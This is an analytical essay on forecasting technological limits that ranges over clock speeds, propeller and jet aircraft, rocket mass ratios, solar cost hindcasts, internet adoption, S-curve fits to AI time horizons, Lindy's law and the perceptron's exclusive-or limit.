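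If clock speeds had kept rising at their 1979 to 2004 pace, desktop processors would now run at about 1,300 GHz. TweakTown's *Intel Core Ultra 7 270K Plus CPU Review* (2026) lists maximum speeds of 5.2 to 5.7 GHz for Intel's current desktop line, and TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz* reports that AMD's desktop chips have stayed at 5.7 GHz since 2022. AMD's next generation is rumoured to exceed 6 GHz, though Hardwareluxx's *AMD Zen 6* notes that the company has not confirmed this.

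Still, the ceiling has moved a little, as one would expect of a trade-off. Physical law fixes how fast the leak grows as the threshold falls, but the people who build and buy computers decide how much heat is acceptable. Several of the Intel chips that TweakTown lists can draw 250 watts, well above the level that Otellini said nobody could ship. Enthusiasts have run processors above 9 GHz by cooling them with liquid helium.

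Meanwhile the number of transistors on a chip kept rising. In June 2001 Intel's director of transistor research said the company had not found a fundamental limit to making transistors smaller. He was right, but this did not help raise the clock rate. In August 2004, between its two cancellations, Intel (2004) announced a memory chip with more than half a billion transistors. By 2010 Intel had a processor with 2.3 billion transistors, more than twice Gelsinger's forecast, but its clock rate was a small fraction of what he had forecast for that year.

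The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that transistor counts could not have kept doubling for decades without Dennard scaling, because the chips would eventually have melted. That is plausible for the decades when each generation of chips also ran faster. Afterwards, designers could keep adding transistors by holding the clock rate down and leaving a growing share of the chip idle at any moment. Transistor counts and clock rates had risen together for so long that people treated them as one trend, but only the rise in clock rates needed the voltage to keep falling.

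### Aircraft speed

Designers of propeller aircraft faced a trade-off of much the same sort. The tips of a propeller travel forwards with the aircraft and round in a circle at the same time. If the aircraft flies at speed v and the tips circle at speed w, they move through the air at

√(v² + w²)

A propeller tip's speed through the air combines its rotation with the aircraft's forward motion. As this combined speed approaches the speed of sound, shock waves form on the blades, drag rises sharply and the engine's power produces less thrust. Sound travels at about 300 metres per second at cruising altitude. When an aircraft flies at 540 km/h (150 metres per second), its propeller tips can circle at up to 260 metres per second before they reach the speed of sound. At 900 km/h that limit falls to 166 metres per second, and it is zero when the aircraft itself flies at the speed of sound.

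American engineers had measured the effect on blade sections in a wind tunnel by about 1920, when aircraft were far too slow for it to matter much. Fritz Wendel set a speed record of 755 km/h in a Messerschmitt in April 1939, and propeller aircraft with piston engines have since raised it by only about 100 km/h. As with processors, the limit is not absolute. The Soviet Tu-95, a bomber with turbine engines and enormous propellers, can fly at about 900 km/h with its blade tips moving faster than sound, but it is notoriously noisy.

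Jets and rockets have no propeller to limit them. Alexander uses the airspeed record as his example of tools that each improve until they reach a limit. He writes that the last of these tools, the ramjet, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. (A ramjet needs no compressor because the aircraft's own speed forces air into the engine.) His number matches the record of 3,529.6 km/h that an American SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft set in July 1976, but the SR-71's engines were turbojets. At high speed, ducts carried some of the air around the core into the afterburner, so the engines worked partly like ramjets.

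Ramjets can also exceed 3,500 km/h. In 2004 NASA's X-43A, a small uncrewed aircraft, flew at nearly ten times the speed of sound using a type of ramjet in which the air stays supersonic throughout the engine. The fastest piloted aircraft was the X-15, a rocket plane that reached 7,274 km/h in October 1967. It does not hold the official speed record because a bomber carried it into the air.

Alexander says that a smart engineer could have determined where ramjets max out. For a particular aircraft, an engineer could indeed have done something like it, by looking at heat. Air that an aircraft brings to a stop against its nose warms up to

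T₀ = T × (1 + 0.2 M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air, measured from absolute zero, and M is the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. High up, T is about 217 kelvin, or −56 °C. At twice the speed of sound the nose gets to almost 120 °C, and at the speed of the SR-71's record it gets to over 400 °C. The first figure is about as much as aluminium alloys can stand for thousands of hours, which is why the designers of Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, settled for about Mach 2. The SR-71 needed titanium. Someone who knew the formula and the materials could have stated either limit before the aircraft existed.

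Ordinary airliners stopped getting faster well before they reached any such limit. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 300 km/h, and the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, at about 900. Another tripling in the next 22 years would have brought airliners to 2,700 km/h by 1980, and many people in the industry expected something like that. When Boeing launched the 747 in 1966, its planners thought that supersonic airliners would soon take over long-distance passenger travel, so they put the cockpit above the main deck to let the nose open for freight, which they expected to become the aircraft's main use.

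Concorde entered service in 1976 at about 2,150 km/h, not far below the line. But it burned roughly as much fuel to cross the Atlantic as a 747 did, while carrying about a quarter as many passengers. Airlines retired it in 2003, and Boeing kept building the 747 until 2022. Today's airliners still cruise at about 900 km/h.

It is harder to say when a forecaster could have known this. Engineers could estimate Concorde's drag, and therefore its fuel cost per seat, before it flew. Demand was harder to predict. In the early 1970s airlines held options on more than 70 Concordes, which would have misled anyone who took them as evidence of what customers wanted. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options in January 1973. Later that year the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the sonic boom, and the price of oil jumped. Only the national airlines of the two countries that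 built Concorde ever bought it.

Alexander is probably right that an economist could have seen that no country had enough reason to pay for a faster record. For airliners, the same judgement depended on oil prices and noise laws, which nobody could have calculated from the aircraft's design. Such a limit can also rise without any improvement in the tool, if fuel gets cheap enough or governments change the rules.

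### Rockets on a larger Earth

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that a tool can be very useful and still have no prospect of reaching a particular goal. He compares current AI to aircraft and human-level intelligence to the Moon. Aircraft changed war, trade and travel, but no amount of work on them would have taken anyone to the Moon, because that needed rockets. He adds that even rockets worked only because the Earth is small enough. If the Earth had twice its diameter, he writes, today's chemical rockets probably could not put people into orbit, and at four times the diameter, chemical rockets might never be enough.

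His claim about rockets is easy to check. Brooks points out that surface gravity is proportional to a planet's radius if its density stays the same. What matters more for a rocket is the speed needed to stay in orbit, which is the square root of gravity times radius. Since gravity grows in proportion to the radius, so does orbital speed. Turned round, the rocket equation makes the ratio of full to empty mass e^(Δv/u), which grows exponentially with the speed to gain. With the best hydrogen engines (u = 4.5 km/s), and if the losses to gravity and air grow in step with orbital speed, the ratios are as follows:

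| Radius of the planet | Speed to gain | Mass ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's | 9.4 km/s | about 8 |
| Twice Earth's | 18.8 km/s | about 65 |
| Four times Earth's | 37.6 km/s | about 4,300 |

These ratios ignore the weight of tanks and engines, and the fact that real rockets drop their empty stages on the way up. A rougher method includes both. A good launcher on Earth delivers about 4 per cent of its take-off mass to orbit, so a ten-tonne crewed capsule needs a 250-tonne rocket. To gain twice the speed, engineers could in effect put that rocket, fully fuelled, on top of another launcher 25 times as heavy, or 6,250 tonnes. SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket yet flown, weighs about 5,000 tonnes at take-off.

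So Brooks is only half right about the planet of twice the diameter. Existing rockets would fail there, but a chemical rocket somewhat heavier than the largest of them could probably carry a few people into orbit, if its engines could lift it against double gravity. On the planet of four times the diameter, the capsule would need a rocket of nearly four million tonnes. No law of physics forbids building one, since the rocket equation allows any speed for a large enough mass ratio. But that ratio grows exponentially with the speed needed, which makes the rocket absurdly large, so in practice Brooks's "never" seems fair.

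If rocket engineers on each of these three planets recorded their progress, their charts could be identical. Exhaust speed depends on the fuel and the engine, so it would climb in the same way on all three as the engineers moved from black powder to hydrogen. Their tanks would also get lighter and their rockets bigger. Yet the smallest planet would have a space programme, while the largest would almost certainly never have one. To tell which planet they were on, the engineers would have to measure its gravity and radius and put them into the equation.

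People could work out whether chemical rockets would reach space long before they had rockets capable of it. Brooks says that two hundred years ago nobody could have argued convincingly either way about reaching the Moon with chemical rockets. But in 1903, 54 years before the first satellite, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation and proposed burning hydrogen with oxygen.

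No one has yet done for AI what Tsiolkovsky did for rocketry, as Brooks more or less admits when he writes that we don't know how deep our gravity well is. His analogy therefore can't support his conclusion that human-level intelligence will stay out of reach "for a long, long time", because someone who doesn't know the depth of the well has no more reason to call it deep than shallow. He says openly that he held the belief first and looked for an analogy afterwards. Brooks also claims that current methods have a ceiling and will never reach human-level intelligence. For propellers, such a claim rested on the speed of sound and a measured loss of thrust, but Brooks offers nothing comparable for deep learning.

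## Whether past data can show a limit in advance

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher of science Karl Popper distinguished laws of nature, which hold everywhere, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions that sustain them. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints the main passages, including Popper's example of a thread that breaks. Explaining the break requires a law (threads of this make break under loads of more than one pound) and a fact about the case (someone hung two pounds on this one). A trend also depends on facts about the case, which people tend to forget when they extend the trend.

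Popper was attacking theories of history such as Marxism. He pointed out that Marx's trend towards an accumulation of the means of production would hardly continue in a rapidly shrinking population. People have made the same mistake about technology. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling. Adams turned this into a "Law of Acceleration" and later extended it to human thought. He expected the rate of progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

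The rise in processor clock rates was a trend in Popper's sense because it depended on a condition, which was that engineers could keep lowering the voltage. A chart of clock rates would not have shown the voltage. Jordan (1963) explains in *Philosophy and Ideology* that even if we know some of the conditions behind a trend, we can't be certain that we know all of them, so we can't say how long it will last.

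Popper went further in his 1957 preface, which naimisha_forest quotes in *Can we predict the future course of history?* He claimed to have refuted the possibility of predicting historical developments to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them. That seems to cover most of technology. But he accepted predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, and an engineer who calculates how hot a chip will get at a given voltage is making that kind of prediction.

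### Two curves that start alike

Suppose that a forecaster has an accurate record of a measure and no idea what drives it. To see whether the record could reveal a ceiling, compare two curves that both start at 1. One is the exponential e^(0.5t), which doubles about every 1.4 units of time. The other is an S-curve with a ceiling of 100:

y = 100 / (1 + 99 × e^(−0.5t))

The S-curve grows at a rate of 0.5 × (1 − y/100), so it starts at almost the same rate as the exponential and slows as it approaches the ceiling.

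| Time t | Exponential | S-curve | S-curve lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 6% |
| 6 | 20 | 17 | 16% |
| 8 | 55 | 36 | 35% |
| 10 | 148 | 60 | 60% |

The percentage by which the S-curve falls below the exponential is always close to the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. At t = 6, for example, the S-curve is at 17 per cent of its ceiling and 16 per cent below the exponential. If measurements are typically off by 10 per cent, a ceiling therefore begins to show only when the measure has reached about a tenth of it. From there, an exponential would reach the ceiling in 3.3 doublings.

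Detecting a limit in advance is harder in practice, because the forecaster has to estimate the early growth rate from the same data. An exponential fitted to the S-curve's values at t = 0, 2, 4 and 6 starts at 1.02 and grows at a rate of 0.472 instead of the true 0.5. It stays within about 3 per cent of the S-curve from t = 0 to t = 6, because the slightly lower rate accounts for most of the slowdown. Its forecast for t = 10 is 114, which is nearly twice the true value and above the ceiling.

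Estimating the ceiling's height takes even better data. At t = 4, an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 is only about 6 per cent above one with a ceiling of 100. The estimate becomes reliable only around the inflection point, where the curve stops steepening and begins to flatten. For this type of S-curve, that point comes at half the ceiling, here at t = 9.2, so the measure has less than one doubling left by then.

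*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* notes that the success of an extrapolation depends on choosing a suitable curve. Past data give almost no help with that choice when a tool is still far below its limit.

### How well cost trends have held

Individual discoveries may be unpredictable while their combined effect on, say, the price of a solar panel is fairly regular. The way to find out how often trends break is to make many forecasts from old data and compare them with what happened. Published extrapolations often lack such a test. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* reviewed 327 papers in full and kept 25. One of its criteria was that a paper check its forecasts against data not used to fit the model.

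Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a simple forecasting method on the costs of 53 technologies. Nearly three quarters of these are chemicals and metals, and the rest include transistors, hard disks, solar modules, DNA sequencing, American milk and Japanese beer. The model behind the method is a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

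The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The shock is random, and its effect doesn't fade. If a shortage pushes up the price, the next year's change starts from the higher price. But someone who fits a straight line to the logarithm of the price assumes that the price will return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

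They tested it by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available by then. From each date, they estimated the drift from the six latest yearly costs (five yearly changes), forecast each following year up to 20 years ahead and recorded the errors. They repeated this from every possible starting date, which produced 6,391 forecasts.

They also worked out how large the errors should be if the model is right. For a drift estimated from m yearly changes and a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

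(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

in units of the estimated variance of the yearly shocks. The τ inside the bracket comes from shocks that accumulate. The τ²/m comes from a slightly wrong estimate of the drift, which does more damage the further ahead one looks. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate the size of the shocks from a short record.

With m = 5, the squared error is 2.4 for a forecast one year ahead and 60 for one ten years ahead, so the typical error grows fivefold. Even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly, the typical error would grow about threefold.

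The actual errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but their squares were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to correlation between shocks, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. Once they allowed for this with one extra number, the same for all 53 technologies, the model matched the errors well over the whole 20 years. However, they chose that number to fit the errors, and they say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified.

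Solar modules show how uncertain a forecast date can be. Their price fell by about 10 per cent a year over the 33 years from 1980, with yearly shocks of about 15 per cent. Estimated from those years, and with the correlation included, the model gives a median price ten years ahead of 37 per cent of the starting price. One standard deviation is a factor of about two in either direction, and there is roughly one chance in twelve that the price will have risen. At 10 per cent a year, the price takes about seven years to halve, so a forecast that modules will reach a certain price in ten years could easily be wrong by seven years, even if the price has no lower limit.

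A faster trend doesn't necessarily make a projected date much more certain. An error of a given size shifts the date by fewer years when the trend is steep, but Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, nearly in proportion. The steepness of METR's trend therefore reduces the effect of a wrong threshold on the projected date more than it reduces the effect of irregularities in the trend itself.

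The hindcasts also give some evidence about limits, although the model contains none. If costs had often stopped falling within 20 years, progress would repeatedly have fallen short of the forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found evidence of such a shortfall only for forecasts more than 11 years ahead, where they had less data, and they call it slight. Some trends did break, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

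There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on Farmer and Lafond's results. First, they started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They judged this from the complete records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had, and a technology that improved for a few years and then stalled is more likely to fail such a test. Second, cost may be easier to keep improving than most other measures. Manufacturers can cut it through cheaper materials, larger factories or better designs, so it rarely depends on a single physical quantity in the way that clock rates depended on voltage. Transistors got cheaper by roughly 40 per cent a year over 38 years of data, and that trend could continue after clock rates had stopped rising.

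Most importantly, the test is about how a measure changes over time, not whether a goal is reached. Farmer and Lafond expect solar modules to take 11 years to become cheaper than an imaginary competitor that starts at a third of their price and never improves. But they decline to make the same forecast for solar electricity, because its cost also depends on installation, interest rates and sunshine, and eventually on storage. They had no consistent record of those other costs.

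Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* reviews a decade of this work. In 2018 he and his colleagues tested experience curves, which relate cost to the total amount produced so far rather than to time. These often gave similar forecasts to those based on time, because production tends to grow exponentially. In 2021 Meng, Way and colleagues checked forecasts from such models and from experts against the observed 2019 costs of several energy technologies. The models did better overall, but both sets of forecasts underestimated progress for almost every technology.

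The solar forecast was wrong in the same direction. Its median for 2024 was about 27 cents per watt in 2013 dollars. Modules sold on the world market that year for a little over 10 cents, which was still within the forecast's 95 per cent range.

### Ceilings called too early

Official forecasters made larger errors about solar power. Alexander gives the example of the World Energy Outlook, a yearly report by the International Energy Agency. Its projections repeatedly showed the amount of solar power installed each year levelling off, but that amount kept rising. The agency can reply that these are scenarios based on government policies, not forecasts. But energy modellers elsewhere made similar mistakes. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 per cent a year and none exceeded 6 per cent, while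 the actual fall was about 15 per cent a year.

Extending the curve would not have worked either. Farmer and Lafond mention a simple extrapolation in which solar energy supplies 20 per cent of the world's energy consumption by 2027, and contrast it with the agency's high-renewables scenario, in which solar panels generate 16 per cent of electricity in 2050. In 2024 solar panels generated about 7 per cent of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy that people use. The extrapolation will therefore miss by a wide margin, and solar panels will probably reach the agency's 16 per cent decades before 2050.

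Total solar capacity grew by about 40 per cent a year in the first half of the 2010s and by somewhat under 30 per cent a year afterwards, so Alexander's claim that deployment grows at the same rate every year is too simple. Growth was slowing, as the agency's analysts expected, but far more gradually than their projections implied.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, similarly misjudged the growth of the internet. In *The end of the internet rush* (Modis, 2005), he reported that growth was slowing everywhere, with 68 per cent of people online in the United States, 45 per cent in Europe and 8 per cent in the rest of the world. He expected American use to level off near 72 per cent. He declared the boom years over and wrote that the rest of the world would not see significant growth for a couple of decades.

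Ten years later, 78 per cent of rural Americans were online, according to Pew survey data reported by Telecompetitor, and people in towns and suburbs were more likely to be online than they were. American use did eventually flatten. Pew Research Center's *Internet, social media use and device ownership in U.S. have plateaued* (2018) found it almost unchanged since 2016, at nearly 90 per cent of adults. (Modis counted the whole population, so the figures are not quite comparable.)

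Modis was further off about the rest of the world. Asymco's *on the future of the internet and everything* (2014) puts worldwide use at 2.5 billion people, or 35 per cent, at the end of 2012. Even if everyone in the United States and Europe was online by then, at least 23 per cent of people elsewhere must have been too, nearly triple the share seven years earlier.

Modis was wrong partly because going online in 2005 usually meant owning a computer and paying for a fixed line, whereas smartphones later brought in many people on lower incomes. He may have been roughly right about the ceiling for the internet as people used it in 2005, since only 65 per cent of American adults had broadband at home in 2018 (though that share has risen since). Popper's point about trends also applies to ceilings, because a ceiling estimated from a curve is an extrapolation and holds only while the conditions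 behind it last.

Asymco did not need to estimate the ceiling, because a share of the population cannot exceed 100 per cent. If a share P follows an S-curve with that ceiling, the logarithm of P/(1 − P) rises in a straight line. Worldwide internet use followed such a line from about 9 per cent onwards, more smoothly than use in individual countries. Taking the ceiling from the definition of the measure is more reliable than inferring it from the shape of the data, although the real limit may be below 100 per cent because some people may never go online. APNIC's *Life on the Internet adoption curve* (2026) explains that growth tapers off when there is nobody new to reach, or when connecting the remaining people costs more than it would bring in. It places much of the internet in that phase now, two decades after Modis placed it there.

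### An S-curve fitted to AI progress

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) looked for a ceiling in METR's time horizons, the length of tasks that AI systems complete half the time. They fitted an S-curve to the 15 models that were the best when released, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had also fitted an S-curve, but found an inflection point far in the future.

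This kind of curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the date of that point also implies a ceiling. METR had measured time horizons of one and a half to two hours for the leading models released around then. The fitted curve would therefore level off at somewhat over three hours.

The S-curve has a much lower mean squared error than METR's exponential (27.37 against 339.93), but Ge and colleagues warn that the two numbers are not directly comparable. They fitted their S-curve to minimise squared error in the time horizon itself, which is what the score measures, whereas METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the time horizon.

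Whether errors are measured in minutes or on a logarithmic scale matters a great deal for data that range from seconds to hours. In minutes, missing a 160-minute time horizon by 10 per cent adds 16² = 256 to the sum of squared errors, while a tenfold miss for GPT-2, whose time horizon was a few seconds, adds less than 1. The S-curve could therefore get an excellent score by following the last few models closely. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-2 miss would count for much more than the 10 per cent miss. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers, one more than the exponential. Neither score tests a forecast, since both come from the data used to fit the curves.

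Ge and colleagues also offer a reason why progress might flatten. In their second model, a system's time horizon is the product of two parts, one for the underlying language model and one for training it to reason step by step, and each part follows its own S-curve. They prove that a product of several S-curves can keep growing rapidly until the last one passes its inflection point, like the "cascade of S-curves" that the inventor Ray Kurzweil describes for technology as a whole. In their fit, the underlying models reached their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to reach its own in June 2026. After that, they argue, growth would continue only with another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and nobody can tell from the data whether one is coming.

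They say they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast. They also call continued exponential growth plausible, and write that data alone cannot in general rule out either possibility.

Alexander ranks the paper first in a mock hall of fame for S-curves announced too soon, because the next model exceeded the ceiling it predicted. Anthropic released that model, Claude Opus 4.6, in the month the paper appeared, and METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours. That figure is on a different scale from the paper's, because METR had since changed its set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's time horizon from about 137 minutes to 214. Raising the ceiling in the same proportion puts it at about five hours, less than half of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon.

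This rules out the fitted ceiling, but not the whole argument. The two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so a February result above both curves hardly helps to choose between them. The result does not show that growth is exponential either, because anyone could fit a new S-curve with a higher ceiling to data that include Claude Opus 4.6. But a fitted ceiling that rises with each new result does not show in advance where the real one is. The United Nations demographers whom Alexander criticises did something similar when they kept moving the point at which birth rates would level off.

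### A rule for trends that nobody understands

Alexander proposes a fallback for people who don't know what drives a trend. He calls it Lindy's Law, the assumption that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. Suppose that we come across a trend of age a at a random moment in its life. We are then as likely to be in its first half as in its second, and more generally every fraction of its life is equally likely to lie behind us. The trend will survive for at least x more years only if the fraction behind us is less than a/(a + x). The chance that it ends within x years is therefore

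x / (a + x)

If a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, for example, the chance that it erupts within the next hour is 60/70, or 86 per cent. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in a billion. Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019. It was seven years old when he wrote, so the chance that it ends within another two years is 2/9, or 22 per cent.

The same formula gives a probability for the continuation premise. In the abstract example of a measure that has to grow from 1 to 160, the trend line reached 160 after 29 months. If that trend were already seven years (84 months) old, its chance of lasting another 29 months would be 84/(84 + 29), or 74 per cent.

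However, the answer depends heavily on the chosen start date, and for AI there are several reasonable choices:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957, Rosenblatt's perceptron | 69 | 3% | 13% |
| 2012, neural networks' breakthrough in recognising images | 14 | 13% | 42% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 | 22% | 59% |
| 2024, when METR's series began to rise faster | 2 | 50% | 83% |

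Alexander admits that the choice of 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. The last row also shows that a trend can end by speeding up. The rule's 22 per cent is therefore the chance that the trend changes at all, not the chance that progress stalls.

Alexander writes that we might expect the trend to continue "on average" for another seven years, but seven years is the median. The mean is infinite, because the chance of survival falls so slowly under the formula he uses. The formula also gives the trend a 7 per cent chance of lasting another 93 years. If time horizons doubled every seven months for that long, they would double about 160 times and end up far longer than the age of the universe. A 7 per cent chance of that is not credible, so the formula is usable only for fairly short periods.

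It also assumes that we come across the trend at a random moment. But people start to ask how long a trend will last once it has become impressive or alarming, which for some trends may be late in their life. This is hard to correct for, because nobody knows how impressive a trend has to be before people notice it.

Even a little knowledge of a trend's cause should override the rule, as Alexander agrees. Mark Twain jokingly extended 176 years of the Lower Mississippi's shortening by another 742. Under the rule, the trend has a 19 per cent chance of lasting that long (176/918). But the river shortens by cutting through its own bends, and it would run out of bends before then, so the chance is zero.

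Processor clock rates are a more realistic test. They had been rising for about 21 years when Intel promised 10 GHz in December 2000. The rule would therefore have given a 4/25, or 16 per cent, chance that the rise would end by 2004, which it did. The voltage and power figures that Intel published with its promise would have justified a much higher estimate.

Farmer and Lafond make this type of argument about coal. The cost of building coal plants fell for much of the twentieth century, but the plants make up only about 40 per cent of the cost of electricity from coal. Fuel makes up about another 40 per cent, and the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Even if the plants cost nothing, the electricity would still cost about 60 per cent as much, and fuel alone would keep it from falling below 40 per cent unless the plants used less of it. The plants turn about a third of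 the coal's energy into electricity, and doubling that share, which would be a very large improvement, would only halve the fuel bill. The cost of solar modules halves in about seven years. Someone who extended the trend in plant costs to predict very cheap electricity from coal would have missed this limit, which shows up only when the cost of the electricity is split into its parts.

Alexander argues that people who say AI will never reach some alarming level must either model what drives progress or accept the rule. That is a fair demand, but it applies equally to people who say AI will reach that level by some date. If they don't model what drives progress and date the trend from 2019, the rule gives only a 41 per cent chance that the trend will last another ten years.

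Alexander notes that forecasters of AI progress know how data centres work and what they cost, but not why larger models perform better or how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data. They can combine the rule with what they know. Suppose that investors could afford only four more years of spending growth at the present rate. The rule gives the trend a 64 per cent chance of lasting longer than that, but this figure does not account for the limit on spending. The forecaster would instead have to estimate how likely cheaper methods are to make up for the missing investment.

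## When a new tool takes over from one that has reached its limit

When one tool reaches its limit, people can switch to another to reach the same goal. No processor has reached the clock rates that Gelsinger forecast for 2010. But he also forecast a trillion operations per second, and by 2008 some graphics chips with clock rates below 1 GHz were already achieving that by doing hundreds of simple calculations at once. Anyone who inferred from the limit on clock rates that computers would not reach a trillion operations per second by 2010 would have been wrong.

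"This tool cannot reach the goal" and "the goal will not be reached soon" are therefore different claims, and getting from one to the other takes an extra premise:

1. This tool cannot reach the goal.
2. No other tool will reach it soon.

Therefore the goal will not be reached soon.

People who argue that a goal is out of reach because a tool has a limit usually defend their claim about the limit. They leave out a second premise, that no other tool will reach the goal, which is harder to support because it covers every tool anyone might invent. Optimists also need a premise about future tools. If they accept that a tool has a limit but still extend the trend line past it, they are assuming that a different technology will take over in time.

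### What a single-layer perceptron cannot compute

Rosenblatt's perceptron has one of the clearest limits in AI. In its most basic form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and threshold after each mistake. If any setting of them can do the task, training will provably find one.

Exclusive-or is the task of outputting 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂, the four possible cases impose four conditions:

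| First input | Second input | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. θ is not negative under the first condition, so 2θ is at least θ, and w₁ + w₂ must exceed θ. But the fourth condition requires that it not exceed θ, so no weights satisfy all four conditions, however long the training lasts. Two weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5 get three of the four cases right, so the highest possible accuracy is 75 per cent.

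*Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) studies larger machines, which add up evidence from many small detectors that each take input from part of a picture. Given a detector for "both inputs are 1", such a machine can compute exclusive-or, so the interesting question was how much of the picture a single detector has to cover.

One of their theorems is that no perceptron can tell whether a figure is all in one piece if each detector sees only a small patch. The proof applies the exclusive-or contradiction to a long figure in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves two pieces again. For the perceptron to get each single change right, that change must add enough evidence to push the total over the threshold. No detector can see both ends, so the evidence from the two changes adds up, and making both pushes the total higher still. The perceptron then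 wrongly classifies the figure as being in one piece.

Bigger detectors help, but they have to grow with the picture. To recognise connected figures on a grid of 100 by 100 points, each detector must cover many hundreds of points. To tell whether the number of black points is odd, at least one detector must cover all of them. This fits Minsky and Papert's account of the hundreds of experiments done by others, in which the machines usually worked well on very simple problems but got much worse as the problems got harder. Making the machines larger rarely helped much.

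### Training more than one layer

The proofs did not cover networks with trainable units between the input and the output, known as hidden units. Minsky and Papert knew that with enough of these, a network could in principle compute anything, but nobody had a reliable way to train them. Near the end of the book, they wrote that they saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues to carry over to networks with many layers, and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They said that a powerful theorem guaranteeing that such networks learn might prove them wrong.

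*Perceptrons* proved a limit for single-layer perceptrons and presented a limit for multilayer networks as a conjecture. Many readers ignored the difference. Papert (1988) wrote that people had taken the book as proof that neural networks were dead as models of the mind, when it had "really demonstrated something much less than this".

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams replied in 1986 with *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*. They first show that a single hidden unit is enough for exclusive-or. The hidden unit turns on only when both inputs are 1, and then sends −2 to the output unit. The output unit also receives 1 from each active input, and turns on if its total exceeds 0.5. One active input gives a total of 1, which turns the output on, while two give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which leaves it off.

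In that example they chose the weights by hand. Learning them was harder, because the output of a perceptron jumps between 0 and 1. A small change to a weight usually has no effect at all, and so gives no clue about which way to adjust it. Rumelhart and colleagues replaced the jump with a smooth curve, which let them calculate an error signal δ for every unit:

for an output unit, δ = (target − output) × output × (1 − output)

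for a hidden unit, δ = output × (1 − output) × the sum of (δ × weight) over the units it feeds

Each weight then changes in proportion to the product of the error signal of the unit it leads to and the output of the unit it comes from. The method became known as backpropagation because the calculation starts at the output and works backwards.

In one run, the network learned exclusive-or after 558 passes through the four cases. Over hundreds of runs, it got stuck only twice. Rumelhart and colleagues also trained networks to tell odd from even numbers of active inputs, for up to eight inputs. They acknowledged that they could not guarantee success on every solvable problem. But the method worked well enough even though nobody had proved the theorem that Minsky and Papert thought might be needed.

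The proof about single-layer perceptrons still holds, and every network trained by backpropagation is consistent with it. But these networks took 17 years to arrive, and another quarter of a century passed before computers and data were plentiful enough for them to dominate AI. Someone in 1969 would have been right to conclude that neural networks would not do much soon, although this did not follow from the theorems, but wrong to conclude that they never would.

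### Trusting the field's trend

Kurzweil thinks that new tools replace old ones according to a law. As Fisher and Severini explain, he expects each technology to level off and its successor to build on it and improve faster, so that overall progress stays exponential. In computing, he counts five kinds of machinery since about 1900: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He traces the pattern back to the Big Bang and extends it to a fusion of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s.

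Gwern Branwen's *Technology Forecasting* points out that a technology fails only if every possible approach to it fails. Critics tend to find one step in a particular design that will probably not work, then dismiss the whole goal. Suppose that a project has four steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of working. The project then has about a 6 per cent chance of success. If engineers have three independent methods for each step, and each method has a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance of success rises to 87.5 per cent for each step and about 59 per cent for the project.

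The Manhattan Project applied this reasoning by developing several ways of producing bomb material at the same time, because any one of them might have failed. Branwen also gives the example of the Wright brothers. A critic could have correctly told them that their machine would never fly like a bird, but this was no reason to think that people would not fly.

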